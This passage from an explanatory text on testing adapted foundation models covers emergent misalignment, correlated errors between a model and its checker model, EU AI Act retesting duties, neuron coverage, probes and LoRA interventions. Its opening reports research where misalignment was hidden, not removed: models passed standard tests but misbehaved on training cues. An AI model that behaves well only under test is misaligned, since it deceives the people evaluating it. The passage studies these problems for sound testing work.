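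They applied EMERGE to eight open models and 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently, so two models with a rate of 20% may need different remedies. But they trained each combination with only one seed, so some of the differences might change with another. They also mention research in which attempts to prevent emergent misalignment only hid it. Those models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues from their training.

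### When one model checks another

A company might use a second model to catch defects that its tests missed. For example, one model could answer customers' questions while another answers the same questions independently, with a person stepping in when they disagree. As with voting on test labels, the two models have to fail on different questions. If each is wrong with probability q, and r is the correlation between their failures, then

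probability that both are wrong = q² + r q(1 − q)

The table shows what this means for 10,000 questions if each model is wrong 10% of the time.

| Correlation between failures | Questions on which both are wrong | Chance that the second is wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 280 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 550 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 820 | 82% |

The person still steps in if the two models give different wrong answers. Suppose each question has four options and independent models choose among the three wrong ones at random. They will give the same wrong answer on about 33 questions in 10,000. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and they choose the same wrong option in 80% of their joint failures, 440 errors get through, about 13 times as many. Testing each model separately would not reveal this difference, because each is 90% accurate in both cases.

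Real models often do agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two large collections of test results. In the first, two models that were both wrong would agree 12.7% of the time if they chose wrong answers at random, and every pair agreed more often than that. In the second, 97.5% of pairs agreed more often than chance. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer or the same base architecture. Two Llama models, one of them based on a closely related language model, gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so replacing the checker with a better model may help less than its accuracy suggests.

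In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Using models from different companies does not necessarily solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. When three forecasts have errors of the same typical size, averaging them multiplies that size by

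√((1 + 2r) / 3)

With an error correlation of 0.77, consulting all three models would reduce the typical error by only 8%. The reduction would be 32% with a correlation of 0.2 and 42% with independent errors.

Some shared errors have causes other than shared training. An unexpected event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, and models may miss the same test questions because the questions are hard or the answer key is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 exam questions. They all chose the same wrong answer to some of these questions, while their answers to others varied. A checker that makes the same errors cannot catch them, whatever their cause.

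Shared errors can also harm the same person repeatedly. Suppose five employers each use a model that wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the models fail independently, the chance that all five reject a given suitable applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they always fail on the same people, the chance is 1 in 5. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that training systems on the same data seems to make such repeated failures more common, and warned that widespread use of a few foundation models could have a similar effect.

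### Who has to retest?

The EU's AI Act divides legal duties between the companies that provide models and those that build on them. It uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same class as foundation models. Providers must document how they trained and tested these models, and inform companies that build on them about the models' abilities and limits. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

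Providers have further duties if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

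A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original model, which the modification has to exceed. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A company above the threshold has a provider's duties, such as documenting training data, only for its modification.

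Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near the threshold. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model that was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, using as many examples as Fraser and colleagues. If each of the 14,624 pairs has 200 tokens and the company goes through them five times, it trains on

14,624 × 200 × 5 = 14.6 million tokens

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning takes about 1.5 millionths of the original computation. The company would need about 228,000 times as many tokens to reach a third of the original computation. But Fraser and colleagues found substantially more compliance with unsafe requests after training on this many examples, and a rank-1 update can cause emergent misalignment. The threshold therefore can't be used to identify which modifications require new safety tests.

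Computation still has the advantage that a company can estimate it before training, whereas it can discover a change in behaviour only by testing. It would also make little sense to require every shop that fine-tunes a chat model on its product descriptions to produce a provider's full set of documents. The Act has separate testing duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, which do not depend on how much computation an adaptation used. These duties have yet to take effect, and they would not cover the shop's assistant.

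Much of the retesting falls to whoever adapts the model, because the provider usually doesn't have the finished system with its prompts, documents and added weights. A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service is an exception, because it holds its customers' adapted models and could run a standard safety test on each one. It could also fine-tune its own model on common harmless datasets before release and publish how the safety scores change.

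The shop can start by sending the same unsafe requests and unrelated questions to the model before and after fine-tuning. If the original model refuses 430 of 440 unsafe requests and the adapted model refuses 390, the shop can read the responses that changed before deciding whether to release the adapted model. The shop has to repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the assistant or the provider replaces the base model.

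## Does neuron coverage show that a test set is sufficient?

A developer who tests a model's behaviour has to decide when to stop. For ordinary programs, testers often look at code coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Researchers have tried to measure something similar in neural networks by counting the neurons that a set of tests activates.

### Code coverage

In the postage program, the tests on four parcels ran seven of the eight statements (single instructions), so statement coverage was 88%. They took five of the six branches, the routes the program can take at its three conditions, so branch coverage was 83%. The tests never ran the statement that made 13 kg parcels free. The four prices would have been the same whatever that statement did, so they are no evidence of whether it is correct.

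Branch coverage is stricter than statement coverage. Suppose the tester deletes the faulty lines and tries two express parcels, one of 5 kg and one of 21 kg. These tests run every remaining statement, but the program never takes the branch for ordinary delivery, so she has covered only three of the four branches.

Code coverage is nearly useless for testing neural networks. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of each of the 15 networks they studied.

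### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input drives its output above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons with an output above t for at least one input) / (number of all neurons)

Here are the outputs of a network with four neurons for two inputs.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
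| Input A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Input B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, input A activates neurons 1 and 4, and input B activates neurons 1 and 3. Together they cover three of the four neurons, or 75%. The same two inputs cover 50% with a threshold of 0.75 and 100% with a threshold of 0.15. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported with it.

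A single threshold also treats outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. *DeepGauge*, a 2018 paper by Lei Ma and colleagues, introduced finer measures. One divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If every neuron in the example has a range of 0 to 1, split into four equal sections, the two inputs reach 7 of the 16 sections, or 44%. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, and the example has none. Another measure counts the neurons that are among the most active in their layer for at least one input. If only the most active neuron counts, input A covers neuron 1 and input B covers neuron 3, so the tests cover two of the four neurons, or 50%.

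These measures look at neurons one by one. NLC, which Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how the neurons in a layer vary together. For a layer with m neurons, it is

NLC = (1/m²) Σ |cov(i, j)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons i and j, including each neuron paired with itself. In the example, neuron 1 is 0.1 above its average on input A and 0.1 below it on input B, while neuron 3 is 0.4 below and then 0.4 above. Their covariance is the average product of these deviations, −0.04. The absolute values of all 16 covariances add up to 0.49, so NLC is 0.49 / 16, or about 0.03.

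Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that this value can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger test set may well be better. Code coverage cannot fall when tests are added, because the code that earlier tests ran still counts as covered.

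Yuan and colleagues addressed this by skipping inputs that lower the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the final value is 62.5, and if 10 and −10 come first, it is 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so there is no value at which a tester could call a test set complete.

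### DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues built neuron coverage into DeepXplore, a program that generates tests. It needs at least two networks for the same task and an input that they all classify alike, such as an image of a handwritten 8. The program changes this input x in small steps to increase

Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁ Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to the original answer, and j is a network the program picks at random. The sum runs over all the other networks. The first two terms push network j towards a different answer while the others keep theirs. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, so increasing it raises coverage. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

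When the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. Pei and colleagues also restricted the changes to keep the inputs realistic, for example by only making a picture lighter or darker. Slightly darkening one picture of a road made a driving network turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left. Starting from 2,000 inputs per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements.

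Pei and colleagues also measured the coverage of existing test sets. The full MNIST test set, which has 10,000 images of handwritten digits, left many neurons uncovered in all three networks at a threshold of 0.75.

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy on MNIST | Neuron coverage of the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 52 | 98.33% | 57.7% |
| LeNet-4 | 148 | 98.59% | 76.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 268 | 98.96% | 83.6% |

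By contrast, the full test set for networks that detect malicious PDF files reached 100% neuron coverage. But DeepXplore started from 2,000 of its files and found 1,103, 789 and 1,253 disagreements for the three PDF networks. A test set can therefore activate every neuron and still miss many errors.

There is better evidence that neuron coverage reflects variety. In LeNet-5, an image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, but two images of different digits shared only 46. A test set with more kinds of digits will therefore tend to cover more neurons.

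Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on MNIST with and without the coverage term. In the first of three runs, the term raised coverage from 69.4% to 70.6% and the average distance between the new images and their originals from 237.9 to 283.3, but disagreements fell from 871 to 776. They regarded the greater distance as a sign of more diverse tests, and argued that many disagreements can have the same cause. But the distance only measures how much each image changed, so it does not show that the remaining disagreements had more causes.

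### Does higher coverage find more errors?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that such programs probably find errors because they search for them deliberately, not because they achieve high coverage. Coverage measures divide a space into sections, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, turned up throughout that space. A search for errors could therefore find them without trying to reach new sections.

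Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness. They trained 25 image classifiers and attacked each in three ways. They then retrained each classifier separately on the images from each attack, which gave them 100 networks. For every network, they measured the coverage of the standard test images and estimated how much an image has to change before the network misclassifies it.

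Neuron coverage was negatively correlated with estimated robustness, with Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29. Kendall's τ compares every pair of networks, and a value of −0.29 means that, leaving out ties, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Retraining on adversarial examples that raised coverage more did not make networks more robust either.

However, Dong and colleagues compared different networks on the same test images, whereas a tester usually has one network and wants to know which test set is better. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied this more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for creating adversarial examples and added a term that raises coverage by rewarding activity spread more evenly over the neurons in a layer. By varying the settings, they generated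 2,095 test sets for eight networks that recognised digits or objects or steered a car. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three desirable properties.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of its inputs make the network fail | 2 | 33 | 29 |
| Its images look more natural | 1 | 44 | 19 |
| The network's answers are spread more evenly over the possible answers | 3 | 21 | 40 |

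The result in the first row may occur because a search with two goals makes less progress towards each. An attack that also has to activate new neurons may no longer choose the change most likely to cause an error. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they did not claim that it is useless. They also cited research suggesting that even ordinary code coverage may not correlate with the number of defects that tests find.

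Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared a coverage-guided search with an attack that follows the gradient of the network's error. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the coverage-guided search was less effective. Retraining on its results raised coverage without a matching improvement in the networks' quality.

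### Coverage in transformer language models

Nearly all of this work concerned images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformer language models: simple neuron coverage, coverage of sections, two kinds of boundary coverage, NLC with and without Yuan and colleagues' remedy, and a measure based on causal links between neurons in different layers. The models included BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to sort news by topic, judge sentiment, recognise duplicate questions and decide whether one sentence follows from another. They also studied translation and summarisation.

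A transformer computes a separate output for each neuron at every token, so Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's outputs over the whole text. This keeps the computation manageable but can hide brief activity. If a neuron outputs 1 on the word "not" and 0 on the other 19 tokens of a review, its average is 0.05, and it counts as inactive at every threshold they used.

The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. It used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, along with two altered copies of the set. Small changes to the texts left the model's answers the same in one copy and made them wrong in the other. For example, a model correctly judged that two questions were different. It still did so when "How" became "Htow", but it called the questions duplicates when "medicine" became "medicwne".

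The table shows how many percentage points of coverage each copy added to the original 5,000 texts.

| Measure | GPT-type models: harmless changes | GPT-type models: errors | BERT-type models: harmless changes | BERT-type models: errors | T5: harmless changes | T5: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Sections, 100 per neuron | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
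| Boundary coverage, both ends | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |

Harmless misspellings raised boundary coverage almost as much as errors did, so a researcher who compared only the original texts with the erroneous ones might overestimate how well it detects errors. Ren and colleagues give two figures for the average additional coverage from errors, 0.32% and 0.28%, and the entries in their table average about 0.23 percentage points. The conclusion is the same for all three. In 16 of 33 comparisons, errors added significantly more coverage than harmless changes. The difference is therefore probably real, but it is too small for a tester to tell from a rise in coverage whether new texts expose errors.

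BERT classified all the original texts correctly, but slight misspellings could make it fail. At a threshold of 0.25, its neuron coverage was already practically 100% on the original texts, so coverage could not rise when Ren and colleagues added the misspelled texts it got wrong.

Coverage did much better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets of near-copies, made by slightly altering a small selection of those texts. One set also contained 5,000 texts, and the other was larger. They expected coverage to be highest for the original texts and lowest for the smaller set of near-copies. This order held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. With Llama 2, for example, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the original texts, 36.2% for the larger set of near-copies and 26.3% for the smaller one. NLC was the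 least reliable measure, and simple neuron coverage often failed at low thresholds because every set covered nearly all the neurons.

Coverage also varied with the balance of categories. In 30 of 33 cases, it was lowest for 2,500 texts from one category, higher for 5,000 from the same category, and highest for 5,000 from two categories.

Yuan and colleagues had earlier used such rankings to judge coverage measures by whether they gave more diverse test sets higher values. Kim and colleagues objected that coverage and diversity are different things, so a good coverage measure need not always agree with the ranking. This objection is weaker against the narrower claim that coverage often reflects diversity. But these were easy cases, since a program that compares the texts directly could also detect thousands of near-copies, and anyone with labelled texts can count the categories.

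The last experiment used coverage to generate tests. Starting from 1,000 texts, a program replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words until it had made 10,000 new texts. When guided by coverage, it kept texts that raised coverage and altered them further.

| Method | Texts that made the classifier fail, out of 10,000 | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | |
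| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| Guided by boundary coverage, both ends | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| Guided by boundary coverage, upper end only | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The paper gives the gain as 4.56% in its abstract and 3.35% in its introduction. The results support the first figure, the increase from 15.89% with random changes to 20.45% with all three measures. None of the methods produced a gain of 3.35 points. Using all three measures produced 29% more failures than random changes, but simple neuron coverage alone made practically no difference.

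Measuring coverage took up to 265 seconds longer for classification and more than two hours longer for translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues compared equal numbers of texts, so we cannot tell from their results whether random changes would have found as many failures in the same time.

Ren and colleagues found this gain when they started with random changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues, whose attacks already followed the gradient towards an error, found that raising coverage tended to reduce the number of failures. Coverage can plausibly improve a search that starts with random changes but hinder one aimed at errors, which would also fit Yan and colleagues' comparison.

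### Why the comparison with code breaks down

When a tester learns that no test ran line 7 of the postage program, she can read the line, work out what kind of parcel would make it run, and look up the correct price. If no test activates a certain neuron, she does not know what kind of text would activate it or how the model should respond. Nobody specified what the neuron should do, and Pei and colleagues noted that it is not always possible to match a neuron to an object or property. Probes and experiments that change neuron activity can give some idea of what a neuron does, but neuron coverage only records whether a test activated it.

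Unlike a line of code that does not run, a neuron below the threshold may still affect the result. With a threshold of 0.75, outputs of 0.74 and 0.76 affect the next layer almost equally, but the neuron counts as covered only at 0.76. Activating a neuron once also does not test it in combination with others. If each of LeNet-5's 268 neurons could only be on or off, there would be almost 5 × 10⁸⁰ combinations, though many may never occur.

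With a foundation model, even low coverage is hard to interpret, because the model's neurons serve many tasks. Suppose a company adapts a chat model to judge film reviews, and its tests cover 40% of the neurons. Many of the others may respond mainly to computer code or Portuguese, and the company would gain little by activating them. Some may respond to sarcasm, which the company does need to test, but the 40% figure doesn't show how many of the uncovered neurons are of each kind. A covered neuron may also take part in other tasks, and its being active while the model judged reviews correctly is little evidence of how it affects answers to medical questions.

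The neurons that a test set activates can also change with the prompt. In the four-neuron network, the tests might activate neurons 1, 2 and 3 under one prompt and neurons 1, 2 and 4 under another. Coverage is 75% both times, but the tests under the first prompt never activate neuron 4. A company that changes its prompt would have to measure coverage again, even though the weights are the same.

Averaging over tokens causes another problem when prompts are long. Suppose the same 180-token instruction comes before each 20-token review. In a GPT-type model, a neuron's output at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so its outputs on the instruction are identical in every test. These outputs make up 90% of the values in each average. A thousand very different reviews could then produce almost the same coverage as one. A tester could average over the review alone, but the result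 would not be comparable with figures that include the instruction.

Measures based on sections or boundaries also need a set of inputs to establish each neuron's normal range. For a small image classifier, this is the training set. Someone who adapts a foundation model often has no access to its pretraining data, which would be too large to run through the model again anyway. If she uses her own fine-tuning examples instead, both the ranges and the coverage depend on which examples she has.

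### What coverage may still be good for

A tester could use coverage to notice that a test set is too narrow. For example, if 5,000 sentences from a CheckList template cover far fewer neurons than 5,000 customer messages do, the template probably leaves out much of what customers write. For a fair comparison, the two sets should be the same size and be run with the same model, prompt, threshold and method of averaging.

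Coverage may also help when labels are expensive. Based on their diversity results, Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose which texts people should label. A company with 10,000 unlabelled messages and money to label 200 could pick messages that each add coverage, instead of picking at random. Ren and colleagues did not test whether models trained or evaluated on such a selection turn out better, or whether comparing the texts directly would work as well at a lower cost.

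The case for using coverage to search for errors is weaker. Measuring coverage requires access to a model's neurons. A tester with that access can usually compute gradients too, so she can run an attack aimed directly at errors. If she can only make random changes, the results on language models suggest combining several measures, since simple neuron coverage found only 15 more failures in 10,000 texts.

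## Can inspecting a model's internals show what adaptation changed?

Neuron coverage measures which neurons a test activates, but not what they do. Testers use other structural methods to investigate what information a model's activity contains and whether the model uses it. With a foundation model, they also want to know whether findings about one adapted model apply to others.

Developers can adapt one foundation model into many different models, which Bommasani and colleagues call the "one model—many models" nature of foundation models. For example, a developer can adapt GPT-3 to film reviews by following each review with "Her sentiment towards the film was" or with "My overall feeling was that the movie was". The two tasks seem closely related, but GPT-3's accuracy differs between them. The weights are the same for both prompts, but the network may use different mechanisms, meaning different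 internal steps from input to output. If adapted models share most of their mechanisms, someone who understands the base model already understands much of every system built on it. Otherwise, each adaptation needs its own analysis. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody knew to what extent adapted models share mechanisms.

They give addition as an example. If researchers find the mechanism a model uses to add two numbers, they can check whether the model also uses it as a step in word problems. If it does, they have more reason to expect correct answers to new word problems. Otherwise, they have to find out what the model does instead.

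### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activity. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, she runs sentences through it without changing its weights and records the vector for each word at one layer. If h is that vector, the simplest probe computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where A and b are the probe's own weights. She trains them on words with known tags, such as "noun" or "verb", and then tests the probe on new sentences.

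High accuracy shows that the probe, a classifier, can predict the tags from the vectors, but most of that accuracy may come from what the probe learned in its own training. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe can learn that "walk" is a verb, as if from a dictionary. The vector then only has to identify the word.

To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on a meaningless task. They gave every word a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences, so "walk" might always be tagged as an adjective. Pretraining cannot have taught a model these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

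| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (the formula above) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it could memorise nearly all the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 and 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may just reflect that it makes the word easier to identify.

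Control tasks have drawn criticism too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, whereas a control task always gives it the same tag. The control task is therefore best done by pure memorisation, unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt instead of a probe and scored 74.5% on random tags and 94.3% on real ones. This was the worst method it tested by selectivity, but another check in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

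*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the tags to someone who already has the vectors. If the probe gives the right tag a probability of 1/2, sending it takes one bit, and at 1/8 it takes three. The total also reflects how complex a probe has to be or how many examples it needs, so a probe that memorises scores poorly even if it ends up accurate.

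All these checks test whether the information is in the vectors. A model can contain information that it never uses for its answers, and no probe can rule this out.

### BERT before and after fine-tuning

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) ran the same probes on the smaller BERT before and after fine-tuning it separately on MNLI, on finding answers in a passage, and on parsing, which here means working out which word each word in a sentence depends on. The table gives the probes' F1 scores on the original BERT, then the change in points for each fine-tuned version and, in the last column, for a BERT with random weights.

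| Information | Original BERT | MNLI | Finding answers | Parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Types of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Who does what to whom | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Which words refer to the same thing | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |

Merchant and colleagues call these changes comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was about 0.7 points. Some of the changes are clearly larger than that, but nearly all are far smaller than the drop caused by using random weights, so most of the linguistic information was still available after fine-tuning.

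The MNLI version's probe score for who does what to whom fell by only 0.4 points. Yet most of McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies, also fine-tuned on MNLI, were usually wrong about sentences with subject and object swapped. The copies' vectors probably contained the information needed, but the copies did not use it reliably. This evidence is indirect, because the probes were run on ordinary sentences rather than McCoy and colleagues' test pairs. Still, it shows why testers should not take a good probe score as a sign that a model will behave well.

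A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. To look for other changes, Merchant and colleagues took 5,000 tokens and calculated the similarity between each pair of their vectors, first in the original BERT and then in a fine-tuned version, and correlated the two sets of similarities. If the vectors keep their positions relative to one another (for example, "doctor" stays close to "nurse" and far from "ran"), the correlation will be high even if every vector has moved.

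Fine-tuning on MNLI or question answering mainly changed the top layers, while fine-tuning on parsing changed the model from about the fifth of its 12 layers upwards. The changes were large on texts like the fine-tuning data but smaller on other texts. A tester who compares the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text may therefore underestimate what fine-tuning did.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found, across five tasks, that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart but largely preserves their original arrangement. For example, positive and negative film reviews would move apart, while two similar positive reviews would tend to stay close. Both studies suggest that a fine-tuned BERT shares much of its internal organisation with the original. But neither kind of comparison can show which of the remaining differences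 cause the new behaviour.

### Causal interventions

In a causal intervention, a researcher changes part of a model's activity while it runs and observes what happens to the output. Suppose a probe finds a direction v, with length 1, that separates film reviews with a negation from those without. The researcher can remove this direction from a vector h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from the vector h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the model now treats "not good" as "good", it was probably using the information encoded along v. If its answer stays the same, it may not use that information, or it may also get it from somewhere else. An answer can also change because the altered vector is unlike anything the model normally produces, so the researcher should remove a random direction as well and compare the effects.

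### A common part and a remainder

Gröger and colleagues used interventions to study adaptation. They trained their 18 models on nine behaviours in addition to the 17 tasks on which they compared LoRA with their shift adapter, for a total of 26 benchmarks. Four behaviours were styles, such as answering in French or like a pirate. Three were transformations, such as copying the input or returning its last word. The other two followed arbitrary rules: a cipher that replaced the first letter, and a table that assigned a word to each letter of the alphabet.

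For an input x, they subtracted the base model's vector at a layer from the adapted model's and split the difference into two parts:

h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = m + r(x)

Here m is the average change over all inputs, and r(x) is the rest of the change for input x. Suppose LoRA changes the vectors for three film reviews by (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). The common part m is (3, 0), and the remainders are (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). The average squared length of the three changes is 9.67, and the common part accounts for 9 of this, or 93%.

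On the 17 tasks, the common part accounted for 83% of the change on average. The average cosine between the change for an input and the common part was 0.91, so LoRA moved all inputs in nearly the same direction. A LoRA with random weights reached 0.84, so the high cosine alone is weak evidence that the direction matters. Better evidence is that the trained LoRA's common part had a cosine of 0.64 with the separately trained shift adapter, compared with 0.06 for the random LoRA.

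To find out which part of what LoRA adds at each weight matrix produced the gain, Gröger and colleagues tested the parts separately. In one test, they replaced the addition with its common part, a vector that is the same for every input. In the other, they subtracted the common part. The table shows the percentage of LoRA's gain over the base model that remained in each test.

| Benchmarks | Common part only | Common part removed |
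|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85 | 61 |
| 4 styles | 88 | 33 |
| 3 transformations | 92 | 57 |
| Letter cipher | 84 | 33 |
| Lookup table | 64 | 19 |

LoRA had raised average accuracy on the tasks by 12.5 points. The common part alone would keep about 10.6 of these points and the remainder alone about 7.6. Together these exceed the whole gain, so the percentages are not shares of it. Either part alone is enough for most of the improvement on the tasks, but the styles depend much more on the common part.

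The figures also depend on how the researchers estimate and remove the common part. For the table, Gröger and colleagues estimated it at the last token of the input and subtracted it at every position. When they estimated separate averages for the last token and the earlier ones, and subtracted each at the corresponding positions, 84% of the gain on the tasks remained instead of 61%. When they removed everything that LoRA added along the common direction, 75% remained. When they estimated the common part over all positions of the prompt, the order reversed, with the common part alone keeping 70% of the gain and the model without it keeping 93%. The claim that LoRA relies mainly on a common part is therefore less secure for the tasks than the 85% figure suggests.

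LoRA's limit on rank might have produced the common part, so they also trained the same matrices without the limit. The common part then made up 95% of what the update added on the styles and transformations, up from 90% with LoRA. But on the styles, the common part alone kept only 69% of the gain, compared with 87% with LoRA. The share of a change that is common to all inputs therefore doesn't show how much the behaviour depends on the common part. For full fine-tuning, they found almost the same alignment as for LoRA but made no interventions, so its reliance on the common part is unknown.

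### Did the base model already have the skill?

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the capacity for most tasks, and that adaptation mainly pushes it into the right state. A constant push can have different effects on different inputs because later layers combine it with the input. For example, if a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, adding 2 to an input of −3 leaves the output at zero, while adding 2 to an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 3.

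The arbitrary rules test this conclusion because a model could not have learned from pretraining which word the table assigns to K. LoRA's common part kept the smallest share of the gain on the lookup table. However, a shift adapter, which consists only of constant vectors, could learn roughly 200 entries of larger tables. Constant vectors can therefore store new information, so their success on a task does not by itself prove that the base model already had the skill.

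Results on examples outside the training data are better evidence. On new examples, shift adapters trained on 32 examples instead of 80 kept 83% of their gain on the styles and 92% on the transformations. But when they learned the lookup table from eight letters, they correctly answered 28% of prompts containing those letters and almost none containing the other 18. The adapters seem to have stored the table entries, but to have relied mostly on the base model's existing abilities for the styles and transformations.

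These abilities form during pretraining. Gröger and colleagues used LoRA to adapt two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. The earlier checkpoint, which had seen 9 billion tokens, could then use 40 to 42 of them, depending on the seed. The later one, which had seen 105 billion, could use all 42. A behavioural test would hardly have distinguished the two adapted models, but the common part alone produced none of the writing systems in the earlier model and 37 to 40 in the later one. Two models with the same architecture and method of adaptation can therefore do the same thing by different internal means.

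### Adaptation through the prompt

The common part kept less of the gain from in-context learning than from LoRA. Gröger and colleagues put four solved examples in the prompt and isolated the common part of the resulting change in the model's activity, as they had for LoRA. This part alone kept 64% of the examples' gain on the styles and 46% on the transformations, compared with 87% and 89% for LoRA in the same runs. On four of the tasks, the examples' common part kept 42% and LoRA's 83%. These percentages are imprecise because the examples improved those tasks by a median of only 3.3 points.

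Removing the examples' common part eliminated all of the gain on the styles and transformations, but removing a random vector of the same length also eliminated about 85% of it, so the size of the disturbance may explain much of the loss. The evidence is clearer on the tasks, where removing the common part eliminated 61% of the gain and removing a random vector eliminated 20%.

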